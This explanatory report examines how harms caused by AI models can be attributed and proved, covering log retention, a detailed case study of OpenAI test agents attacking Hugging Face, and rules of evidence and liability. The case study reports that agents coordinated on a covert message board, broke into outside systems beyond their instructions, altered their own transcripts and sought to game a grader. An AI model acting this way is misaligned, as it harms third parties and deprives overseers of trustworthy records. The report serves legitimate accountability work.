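An AI agent may be able to change the record of what it did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the OpenAI transcripts it examined, always on a small scale.

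Records therefore have to be kept where the agent cannot alter them. A hash chain does not help if the agent can change an entry before the software hashes it. It is safer to have a separate system record each request and command as it passes, using credentials that the agent's environment does not contain, and accept new entries but no edits. Network equipment and the services that an agent calls can provide further copies. An agent that rewrites its own transcript would then also have to break into those systems, or the difference between the records would reveal the change.

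### How long logs last

Investigators cannot use a log that the company has deleted, even if the log was tamper-evident. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12). Providers and deployers will have to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

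These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. The requirements for systems listed in Annex III of the act, which covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) and the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products as a safety component.

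Even then, the duties will not cover many of the incidents that investigators care about. A general coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the act, so Article 12 would probably not have required Anthropic to log the espionage campaign. Where the article does apply, it requires a record of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but not necessarily every prompt and output.

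Most retention therefore depends on companies' own policies. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted the content of API requests after 30 days, and removed ChatGPT conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them. Anthropic's policy then let it keep conversations for up to two years if its safety systems had flagged them. The longer period helps investigators when a provider notices the misuse, but it doesn't cover attackers who avoid detection, and a victim is most likely to need the log in those cases.

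In the haulage case, the employees might notice the missing salaries only on payday, three weeks after the thief requested the emails. If the provider keeps logs for thirty days, police would then have about nine days to identify it and ask it to preserve the records. They should send that request before they know whether the records are relevant, because they cannot recover deleted logs and can drop the request if it proves unnecessary.

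Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't store their prompts and outputs once it has answered a request. The provider may still keep billing data, such as the time, the account, the model and the number of tokens. Investigators can compare these data with the evidence if the provider keeps them for each request, but not if it keeps only daily totals. A run of 600 requests whose output lengths matched those of the 600 emails, in the same order, would be persuasive even without the text of the outputs.

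### The ChatGPT preservation order

A court can override a company's deletion policy. In a copyright lawsuit that The New York Times had brought against OpenAI, the Times and other news publishers argued that deleted ChatGPT conversations might show users obtaining their articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete.

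The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero-retention agreements. OpenAI objected that the order broke the company's privacy promises to people who had no part in the lawsuit. A district judge rejected the objection in June. The general duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

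In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million of those conversations, after removing details that identified users, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Such a sample suits a copyright case, where the publishers want to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, but it would not be enough for attribution, because an investigator needs one particular conversation and the identity of the account behind it.

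### Privacy and possible compromises

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and nearly all of these people have nothing to do with any crime. A provider that keeps every conversation for years creates a collection that hackers can steal and governments can demand. European data protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. These privacy concerns are strongest against keeping everything in case it proves useful, since any one investigation will need only a tiny part.

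Providers could keep the time, account, model version and address of each request for longer than the conversation. These records take up little space and reveal less than the content, and they can support a match with a victim's log, as the billing data could in the haulage case. They are still personal data, though, and when and where somebody used a chatbot can be sensitive too.

A provider could also delete the text but keep hashes of it. An investigator who already had a phishing email could then ask the provider whether its model had produced it, and nobody could read the other conversations from the hashes. At 500 million outputs a day, one 32-byte hash for each would take up only 16 gigabytes. But changing a single comma changes the hash. The provider could instead hash many short overlapping passages, so that some would still match after light editing. It would also need to hash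 with a secret key, since otherwise anyone who stole the database could test guesses about what people had written.

Hashes don't help when investigators have no text to compare, as in many intrusions. For those cases, a provider could encrypt its full logs and divide the decryption key between itself and an independent body, so that neither could read them alone. A court could authorise both to open one week of one account's records. This protects users only if the independent body refuses broad requests, which a government might pressure it to accept.

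Narrow preservation orders raise fewer objections than storing logs permanently. An order to keep the records of three accounts affects far fewer people than the ChatGPT order did. But a court can issue such an order only if investigators identify the accounts, or at least the provider and the approximate time, before the normal deletion date. The shorter the retention period, the more an investigation depends on the victim noticing the incident quickly and on the provider answering a search request within days.

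## How the Hugging Face intrusion was traced to OpenAI's models

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it three days later without knowing which model was responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly named two of its own models. The companies found the connection almost by accident, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected.

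### What Hugging Face could establish alone

Hugging Face had enough evidence to show how the attack worked. According to its disclosure, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that process users' uploads. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The commands came from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. Staff could also separate real damage from decoy activity. This established the first and last claims in the chain, that an AI system took part and that its actions caused harm.

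Part of the evidence came from a server outside Hugging Face that the agent had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from this server while stopping the attack, according to the company's later summary of its investigation, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from these logs and matched them to records from Hugging Face's own platform.

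None of this identified the model, which ran somewhere else, so even a complete copy of the outside server might not have contained its name. The developer was running the models itself, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. Hugging Face had suggested a jailbroken hosted model (one tricked into ignoring its safeguards) or an open-weight model. Both suggestions were wrong, and an investigator who considered only those two would have started looking for a criminal.

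### The match, day by day

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to find out whether the breach had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the contact under 16 July, but the difference doesn't affect the attribution. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

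OpenAI already had relevant records. Its agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They were supposed to work without internet access and get any software needed from Artifactory, an internal package store. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Three weeks later, nobody had connected this discovery with the news from Hugging Face.

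At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in accounts associated with Artifactory. Investigators traced the activity to ExploitGym and began shutting the test down that afternoon. The agents had been attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. The Hugging Face intrusion had ended six days earlier, and at first nothing suggested a link between the two attacks.

The investigators then found that agents in an earlier test had stored a file with an outside hosting service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to a single account there that the agents had used to store tools and stolen data. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files preserved from the account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own incident, and that its investigation had found the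 same Organization 1 account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

### Why three matches were better than one

Each match could have had another explanation.

| Match | How it could arise if the incidents were separate |
|---|---|
| Two Hugging Face credentials | Some of the credentials the agents used were already exposed online, where another intruder could have found them |
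| The Organization 1 account | The account's login had also leaked publicly, so several intruders could have used it |
| OpenAI's hostname | OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its servers may have had ordinary reasons to contact the site |

How strong the credential match is as evidence depends on where the credentials came from. The agents had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone could have found them, and later took others from Hugging Face's production machines. A match involving the later ones would be much stronger evidence, because only someone who had been inside Hugging Face, or had received them from an intruder, should have had them. In its account of the match, OpenAI does not specify which source the two credentials came from.

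Suppose, using invented numbers, that if the incidents were separate, the credentials would match 1 time in 20, the hostname 1 time in 50 and the account 1 time in 1,000. If the matches were independent, all three would occur by coincidence once in a million times. But OpenAI found the credentials inside the account, so an unrelated intruder who had used that account could have picked them up there. If that raises the chance of a credential match to 1 in 2, the chance of all three is 1 in 100,000, which would still be very strong evidence. A chance match would have been more likely if OpenAI had searched through thousands of other companies' incidents for one that fitted, but it hadn't.

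An outside attacker could also have produced all three matches by breaking into OpenAI, taking control of Artifactory and using it to attack Hugging Face. The matches show that the same party was probably active in both places, but not that it was OpenAI's own agents. To establish that, investigators needed OpenAI's records of the test runs, which show the models receiving their tasks, reasoning about them and issuing the commands.

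OpenAI's wording became firmer as the evidence accumulated. Its technical report says the replaced credentials made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident, and describes the hostname and account as "further substantiating a connection". According to the report's introduction, OpenAI determined on 20 July that the activity was "likely related" to the breach. The next day, OpenAI (2026) used the words "we now know" in announcing that its models were responsible.

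The August report describes these steps in hindsight, so they may look more orderly than they were. They are still a reasonable response to the evidence. OpenAI did not explain why its wording changed from "likely" to "know" overnight, although it could by then have searched its test records for commands sent to Hugging Face.

### Which model did what

In its first announcement, OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July it clarified that the second was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The correction mattered because "pre-release" could be read as a warning about OpenAI's next product.

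OpenAI attributes the main chain of the attack to the prototype, including the first theft of data from Hugging Face's machines and the later access to its source code. Sol's part was smaller. One Sol agent used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. Another repeated an existing exploit on a different machine and obtained temporary credentials, but failed to get wider access. Other Sol agents read small amounts of data from protected datasets. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved were running the prototype and 5% Sol, but it could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

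Outsiders could hardly have worked out this division, because agents running the two models shared stolen credentials and techniques on the Artifactory message board. When a Sol agent repeated an exploit that a prototype agent had developed, Hugging Face would have seen the same method twice in its logs and had no reason to suspect that a different model was using it.

The tests described in earlier sections would not have helped much either. Nobody outside OpenAI had samples of the prototype's writing, so a classifier could at best have returned "unknown" and might well have attributed the text to Sol. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident, so investigators could not query it, and even METR's team, working in OpenAI's offices, had no access.

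The division between the models therefore depends on OpenAI's labelling of its own test runs. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer this result, since it sells access to Sol but not to the prototype. There is no sign that it mislabelled anything, and it did disclose Sol's part. But while Hugging Face's records support the finding that OpenAI's models carried out the attack, they do not support the 95% figure.

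### Why the configuration matters

The Sol agents in the attack had fewer safeguards than the version customers use. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests and had reduced the model's tendency to refuse them, so that it could measure the model's full capabilities. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products.

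These differences may have had a large effect. OpenAI reported that, in its own experiment after the incident, using ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than 100-fold. METR did not investigate whether the missing classifiers would have prevented the attack, but it thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions.

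The statement "GPT-5.6 Sol attacked Hugging Face" is therefore true but incomplete. A company deciding whether to keep using Sol would need to know that the attack involved a different configuration. A court or regulator might count that configuration against OpenAI, because OpenAI chose it and was running the models itself, with no customer to share the blame.

As far as the records show, no one at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their instructions were to exploit only a specified flaw in a given program. Roughly 1,200 agents ended up on the message board, where they sent one another requests and assignments, and about 700 joined the attack. The fifth claim in the chain, that a particular person directed the system, can't be given a simple yes or no here, because OpenAI staff started the test but the decision to attack arose among the agents.

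### CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its account of what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's. This could have been the most useful check, because a reviewer with logs from both OpenAI and Hugging Face could match them action by action. But OpenAI's technical report describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. The report does not separately set out what CrowdStrike tested or concluded, so readers have only OpenAI's statement that the check took place.

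METR's investigation is much easier to assess because METR published its methods and limitations. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators said they had disclosed any removals that were important to their conclusions.

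The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Because OpenAI had selected the transcripts, they tested whether the selection was complete. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The test could not detect an agent that had attacked Hugging Face without using the board, but such an agent is less likely to have been missed because OpenAI chose the first batch of transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion itself.

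The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they had AI agents analyse them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and METR could not rule out that the model had misrepresented some of the evidence. This matters most for conclusions about motives and deception, and less for attribution, because a person can check fairly easily whether a transcript contains a command aimed at Hugging Face.

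The agents might also have changed the evidence. They had altered small parts of some transcripts, and by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the contents of the message board, they had administrator access to the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed the messages significantly.

The investigation provides good evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack. It also corrected Hugging Face's inference that the agent wanted to steal the test answers. The agents' reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into passing tasks that were impossible to solve. But METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, and it neither saw OpenAI's technical report before publication nor checked the claims in it.

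### HiddenLayer's files

The security company HiddenLayer collected its evidence without help from OpenAI or Hugging Face. Its monitoring software found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) reports that the software catalogued 544 files and retrieved 510. Their upload times cover eight and a half hours of the attack, on 11 and 12 July.

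The files are consistent with the other accounts. One contained a cloud credential issued at 18:01:45, and according to OpenAI's timeline, agents were harvesting cloud credentials from Hugging Face's machines at around 17:58 on 11 July. One of the tools searched for the name of the benchmark suite and the group behind its grading service. Hugging Face had sent all the files to VirusTotal for scanning, so other researchers can compare HiddenLayer's copies with the ones there.

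HiddenLayer acknowledges that its analysis "can't independently prove where the files originated". Its confidence comes from having collected the files itself, and it relied on the companies' published accounts for the link to OpenAI's models. The tools gave little indication of who had made them. Some used carefully built encryption, while one was an eight-line program for stealing credentials with almost no error handling. HiddenLayer noticed that the attacker kept repeating its work and listed several possible reasons, including limited memory and many copies of a model running at once. OpenAI's records later showed that hundreds of agents had taken part.

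Hugging Face remains the most valuable outside source because it had its own records and had described the attack before OpenAI came forward. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's detailed timeline of 27 July, so the timeline is less independent than Hugging Face's first disclosure. The two companies' agreement on the matching credentials, hostname and account is good evidence, but their agreement about what happened inside OpenAI is weaker evidence because Hugging Face could only repeat what OpenAI had told it.

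### The claim of earlier activity

In September 2026, another finding raised doubts about how complete OpenAI's account was. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, the researcher who had searched for more of OpenAI's agents after the discovery of the German wiki, made the finding. According to 凤凰网's *再添新线索* (2026), a Chinese news report, he found that from 13 May agents broke into two accounts and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. This looked like an attempt to map the network, but nobody found evidence that it led to a break-in.

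OpenAI's August report describes a smaller incident on 13 May. An agent needed a missing protein database file and used one exposed user credential to check whether Hugging Face had it. On 26 May, according to the report, agents used six exposed credentials to create a repository and set up a web relay. The report dates the first confirmed case of agents writing a file to an outside platform to that evening. If the agents were already sending malformed files on 13 May, the 26 May date is almost two weeks too late.

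An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had already disclosed the events of 13 May and had privately told Hugging Face about the related activity that Wiedermann-Möller found. He did not dispute that the agents were OpenAI's. The remaining disagreement is about how much the agents did and how fully OpenAI reported it.

Two outside experts supported the attribution. 李 reports in *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face* that Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne considered the activity fully consistent with the agents' known behaviour, and that Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective agreed. This is weaker evidence than a matching credential or account, because other agents might behave similarly. However, if Hugging Face's records confirm the May dates, a copycat is unlikely, since nobody published the agents' methods until July.

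Even if OpenAI's agents were responsible for the May activity, it was not necessarily part of the July attack. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found any sign of a link, and OpenAI says its agents' activity on 26 May came from an unrelated research task. The May events are better evidence that OpenAI missed a warning than that the attack began earlier, and the company partly concedes that it missed one. Attorneys general from 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face incident, so more records may become available.

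### If OpenAI had stayed silent or kept no logs

A developer can have complete logs without knowing what they contain. The Record notes that OpenAI might not have identified the attack without Hugging Face's own analysis. The alert on 19 July concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own systems. Without that attack, OpenAI might have had no reason to look for Hugging Face's credentials. Similarly, 李 cites two people who said that OpenAI's staff recognised their agents' part in an incident at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective had found it.

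If OpenAI had discovered the connection and said nothing, Hugging Face would still have known that an AI agent attacked it. The only customer content the agent reached was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. That would have suggested that the agent was taking one of these tests, and therefore that its operator was someone who tests models, such as an AI company, a university or a government institute. The Artifactory hostname would then have pointed to OpenAI. With a court order, investigators might also have obtained login records from Organization 1 and from the company hosting the outside server.

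This evidence would have made it very likely that the attack passed through OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could have suggested that an intruder was using its server, but an intruder with that much access would probably have found something more valuable to steal than the answers to a test. Investigators could therefore have concluded that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible. But they would not have known that the prototype existed, and might well have blamed Sol. They might also have assumed that somebody had jailbroken Sol, and so recommended better safeguards when the problem was how OpenAI ran its tests.

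If OpenAI had cooperated but kept no transcripts, it could still have recovered the message board from Artifactory's storage. The messages would have shown that agents in its tests had planned the attack together. But OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on several models, and the agents chose their own names, often based on their tasks. Without other records linking those names to models, nobody could have divided responsibility between the prototype and Sol. The agents' private reasoning would also have been lost, and Hugging Face's mistaken guess about their motive would have remained the best available explanation.

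A criminal running an open-weight model would have left investigators with even less evidence. The same credentials and Organization 1 account might have turned up in Hugging Face's logs, but they would have done little to identify the attacker because both had leaked to the public or come from the victim. The hostname might have belonged to a server rented under a false name. On 20 July, Hugging Face could compare its records with those of a company that had called to ask for help, which a criminal would have had no reason to do.

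## What courts and regulators require as proof

Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, it was unclear, according to The Record, whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The companies agreed within a week on whose models were responsible, but that did not settle whether anybody had committed a crime or owed compensation. Courts have their own rules about which facts a party must prove, to what standard, and with what evidence.

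### Standards of proof

Courts generally require more certainty when a mistaken decision would do more harm. US law uses five main standards:

| Standard | What it requires | Typical decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts that suggest wrongdoing, not just a hunch | Opening a criminal investigation, though police can often start with less |
| Probable cause | A fair probability of a crime, or of finding evidence of one | Search warrant, arrest or criminal charge |
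| More likely than not | A probability above 50% | Civil liability |
| Clear and convincing | A high probability | Harsher civil sanctions, such as punitive damages in California |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt about any part of the offence | Criminal conviction |

In the haulage case, the provider's records tie the 600 phishing emails to a dental surgery's account. That likely gives police probable cause to search the surgery's computers. But the surgery's access key was in a public code repository, so the records alone don't make it more likely than not that the dentist sent the emails. A civil claim or a prosecution accusing her of the fraud would fail. The victims might do better by arguing that she was careless with the key.

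The US Treasury can impose economic sanctions that freeze a foreign hacker's assets without a trial. If the hacker challenges the decision, a court checks whether substantial evidence supports it, which can be less than the evidence needed to win a civil lawsuit. EU courts reviewing sanctions look for a "sufficiently solid factual basis".

An intelligence agency's "high confidence" doesn't match any of these standards exactly. Under the general US directive, an analyst can have high confidence that two suspects are equally likely, but a claimant with that evidence would lose. The 2018 guide to attributing cyberattacks uses the criminal standard, but an analyst may rely on an informant who will never testify or be cross-examined. Analysts also usually answer a narrower question than courts do. They may have high confidence that a company's model wrote some malware without knowing whether anyone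 at the company was at fault.

Suppose a claimant must prove that a certain model gave some advice, that the model was defective, and that the defect caused an injury. If each part of the claim is 70% likely and the three are independent, the chance that all are true is about 34%. The claimant could still win, however, because US juries normally consider each part separately.

Identifying the model helps even less in securing a conviction. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that prosecutors generally have to prove both a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind. To convict a company of helping with someone else's crime, they must show that it intended the crime to succeed, not just that it knew about it. In 2014 US prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the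 trial. They won convictions against three officers of Backpage, a website whose staff had rewritten prostitution advertisements to disguise them. An AI provider that unknowingly gives a fraudster the same service as everyone else is more like FedEx than Backpage.

Developers can also face charges over their own recklessness, but these are hard to prove. A jury acquitted Ford over a fatal fire in one of its Pinto cars, although prosecutors argued that executives knew of the danger. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, not the company. The main federal hacking offences require intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the Hugging Face break-in.

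### Getting records into evidence

In a US federal trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see a piece of evidence, and the jury then decides how far to believe it. The party offering the evidence must first authenticate it. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, quoted by the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2025), requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is. An engineer can usually meet this low standard by explaining how a provider's logging system works and that it produces accurate records.

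Since 2017, a written certificate from a qualified person has often been enough to authenticate electronic evidence in US federal courts without a live witness. Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process, such as a provider's request log. Rule 902(14) covers copied data, which an examiner can certify by comparing the hashes of the copy and the original. The party offering the evidence must give the other side notice and a chance to challenge the certificate.

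Neither certificate shows that the contents are true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, stresses that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity and not reliability. If a reseller's log recorded another model's answers as Claude's, a certificate could still get the mislabeled log into evidence. Rule 901(b)(9), which covers systems that produce accurate results, blurs the distinction between authenticity and reliability. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a memo for the committee cautioned that abolishing the provision could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

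Prompts can raise a hearsay problem, because courts generally bar out-of-court statements offered as proof of what they assert. A prosecutor can often avoid this problem by using a prompt only to show what somebody told the model to do. The hearsay rule also doesn't normally bar a defendant's own words when the other side offers them.

### A text classifier under the Daubert factors

Expert evidence must meet a stricter standard. Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must convince the judge that the testimony will more likely than not help the jury, rest on enough facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. The Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) gave judges five factors for assessing a method. Some state courts, including New York's, still focus on whether experts in the field generally accept a method.

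Suppose the provider in the haulage case has deleted its records, and an expert wants to testify that a style classifier attributes the emails to a particular company's model.

| Daubert factor | How the classifier does |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone can test it | Well. The expert can generate texts with known models and count the errors |
| Peer review and publication | Partly. Researchers have published such methods, but probably nobody has reviewed this expert's own classifier |
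| Known error rate | Badly. Published rates run from about 3% for full answers and five candidates to nearly 80% for 50-word extracts from altered answers |
| Standards for using it | Badly. Experts have no agreed rules on which models to include, how long a text must be or when to answer "unknown" |
| General acceptance | Badly. Modarres and colleagues warn against using their own method as the only basis for a decision about a person |

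The hardest requirement to meet would be showing that the method was reliably applied to these emails, because they are short, the thief may have edited them, and the true source may not be among the candidates. A judge would probably exclude an unqualified statement that the company's model wrote the emails.

The expert could give more modest testimony if investigators had recovered the thief's prompt. She could run it through twelve plausible models and test the classifier on the emails they produce. Suppose the classifier attributes 80% of the suspected model's emails, and 4% of the other models' emails, to the suspected model. She could then testify that the classifier's result for a typical email is 20 times as probable if the suspected model wrote it as if one of the other eleven did. She should not multiply the figures for the 600 emails together, because the classifier may make the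 same mistake on all of them. A judge might admit this testimony, and the defence could ask the expert whether her twelve models included a fine-tuned copy of the suspected one.

A watermark test would do better on error rates but could do worse on testing if the provider withheld the watermark key from the other side.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to experts, which leaves a gap when a witness who knows nothing about an AI tool reports its answer. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). An officer could likewise paste a phishing email into an online detector and tell the jury which model the detector identified as the source.

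The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Under the version revised in May 2026, the party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. Under a draft note, judges should consider whether anybody has validated the system in similar circumstances and whether the other side can examine it.

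The committee decided in May to have technical experts examine the draft before seeking another round of public comment. Most commenters had found the original term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought the rule premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, responded that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The committee's parent body also took no action in June, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

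The gap matters for attribution because investigators increasingly use AI to analyze their evidence, as METR's team did with the Hugging Face transcripts. If a party offered such an analysis through a witness who could not explain it, it would be unclear whether Rule 702 applied.

Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. Under that approach, a court might treat an agent's report that it had stolen a password much as it would treat a person's claim to have stolen one. Lawyers could use the report to show what the agent was doing, but would need a recognised exception to use it as proof of the theft. That would be a sensible precaution, since during the 2025 espionage campaign Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work.

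The committee is also considering a working draft of Rule 901(c), which would require a party who claims that evidence is a deepfake to produce some evidence that it was fabricated by generative AI. The party offering the item would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists facts that the committee's reporter has suggested could support a challenge, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. If the rule were adopted, a defendant who claims that somebody planted an AI-written log could point to the same facts. In a survey this year, only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded said a litigant in their court had challenged a recording or image as a deepfake.

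### When the defendant has the records

Somebody harmed by an AI system often needs records that only the developer or deployer holds. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, but the claimant must first name a defendant and make a plausible case. If the claimant doesn't know the wrongdoer's name, many courts allow a suit against "John Doe" and a subpoena to a company that can identify the wrongdoer, but the claimant needs to know which AI provider to ask.

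A company that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. If it fails and nobody can recover the data, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge order measures to undo the damage to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to assume that the missing data would have hurt the company (an "adverse inference") only if the company meant to deprive the other side of the data. A provider that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, would probably face no penalty, but one is much more likely if the provider deletes them after receiving a letter from the victim's lawyer.

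Claimants might also argue that it was negligent to keep no logs at all. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court held a tugboat's owner responsible for not carrying a working radio, although most tugs had none. A developer could therefore lose even if its competitors kept equally poor records. But the claimant would have to show that better logging was worth its cost and would have prevented the harm, even though logs are mostly useful after an incident.

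The EU's revised product liability rules make it easier to get at a company's records. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is liable for defects even if it was not careless. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets and confidential information. Article 10 then helps the claimant in several ways:

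- If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut each presumption. Unlike an adverse inference in the United States, the presumption for failing to disclose does not require bad intent. However, Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so it may not help a claimant when a company has already deleted its logs.

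None of these presumptions relieves a claimant of having to show that the defendant's product was involved, but other parts of the directive make that easier. A company that sells a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, so a customer could sue such a company without finding out whose model the agent used. A seller can also become liable if it fails to name its supplier, or a responsible company in the EU, within a month of being asked. The three-year period for bringing a claim starts only when the victim knows, or should know, who the responsible company is.

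The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December to transpose it into national law. Many will probably miss the deadline. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing it. Twelve other states had draft laws, seven had taken early steps and five had shown no public progress. Finland and Sweden planned to use a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive. Models already on the market generally remain under the old rules unless somebody substantially modifies them.

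Many AI incidents also fall outside the directive. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial losses, so the haulage workers could not use it to recover their stolen salaries. Hugging Face could not claim under the directive because it is a company. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and this exemption will cover some open-weight models.

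A separate AI Liability Directive would have let some claimants seek evidence from a company before suing it, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In the interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament is divided over reviving such rules.

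### When several models could be the source

Sometimes even full disclosure will not identify the model. California's Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and decades later she could not tell which had made her mother's pills.

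The court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would pay its market share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made the pills. A later decision limited each company's liability to its own share, so a claimant who sued the makers of 80% of the drug could recover at most 80% of the damages.

Suppose a fraudster uses a cloned voice recording to steal $100,000, and any of four companies' models could have produced the recording. If the companies had market shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they would owe the victim $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $10,000 under *Sindell*. If the largest company searched complete logs and proved that its model had not made the recording, the other three would owe a total of $60,000, unless the court recalculated their shares.

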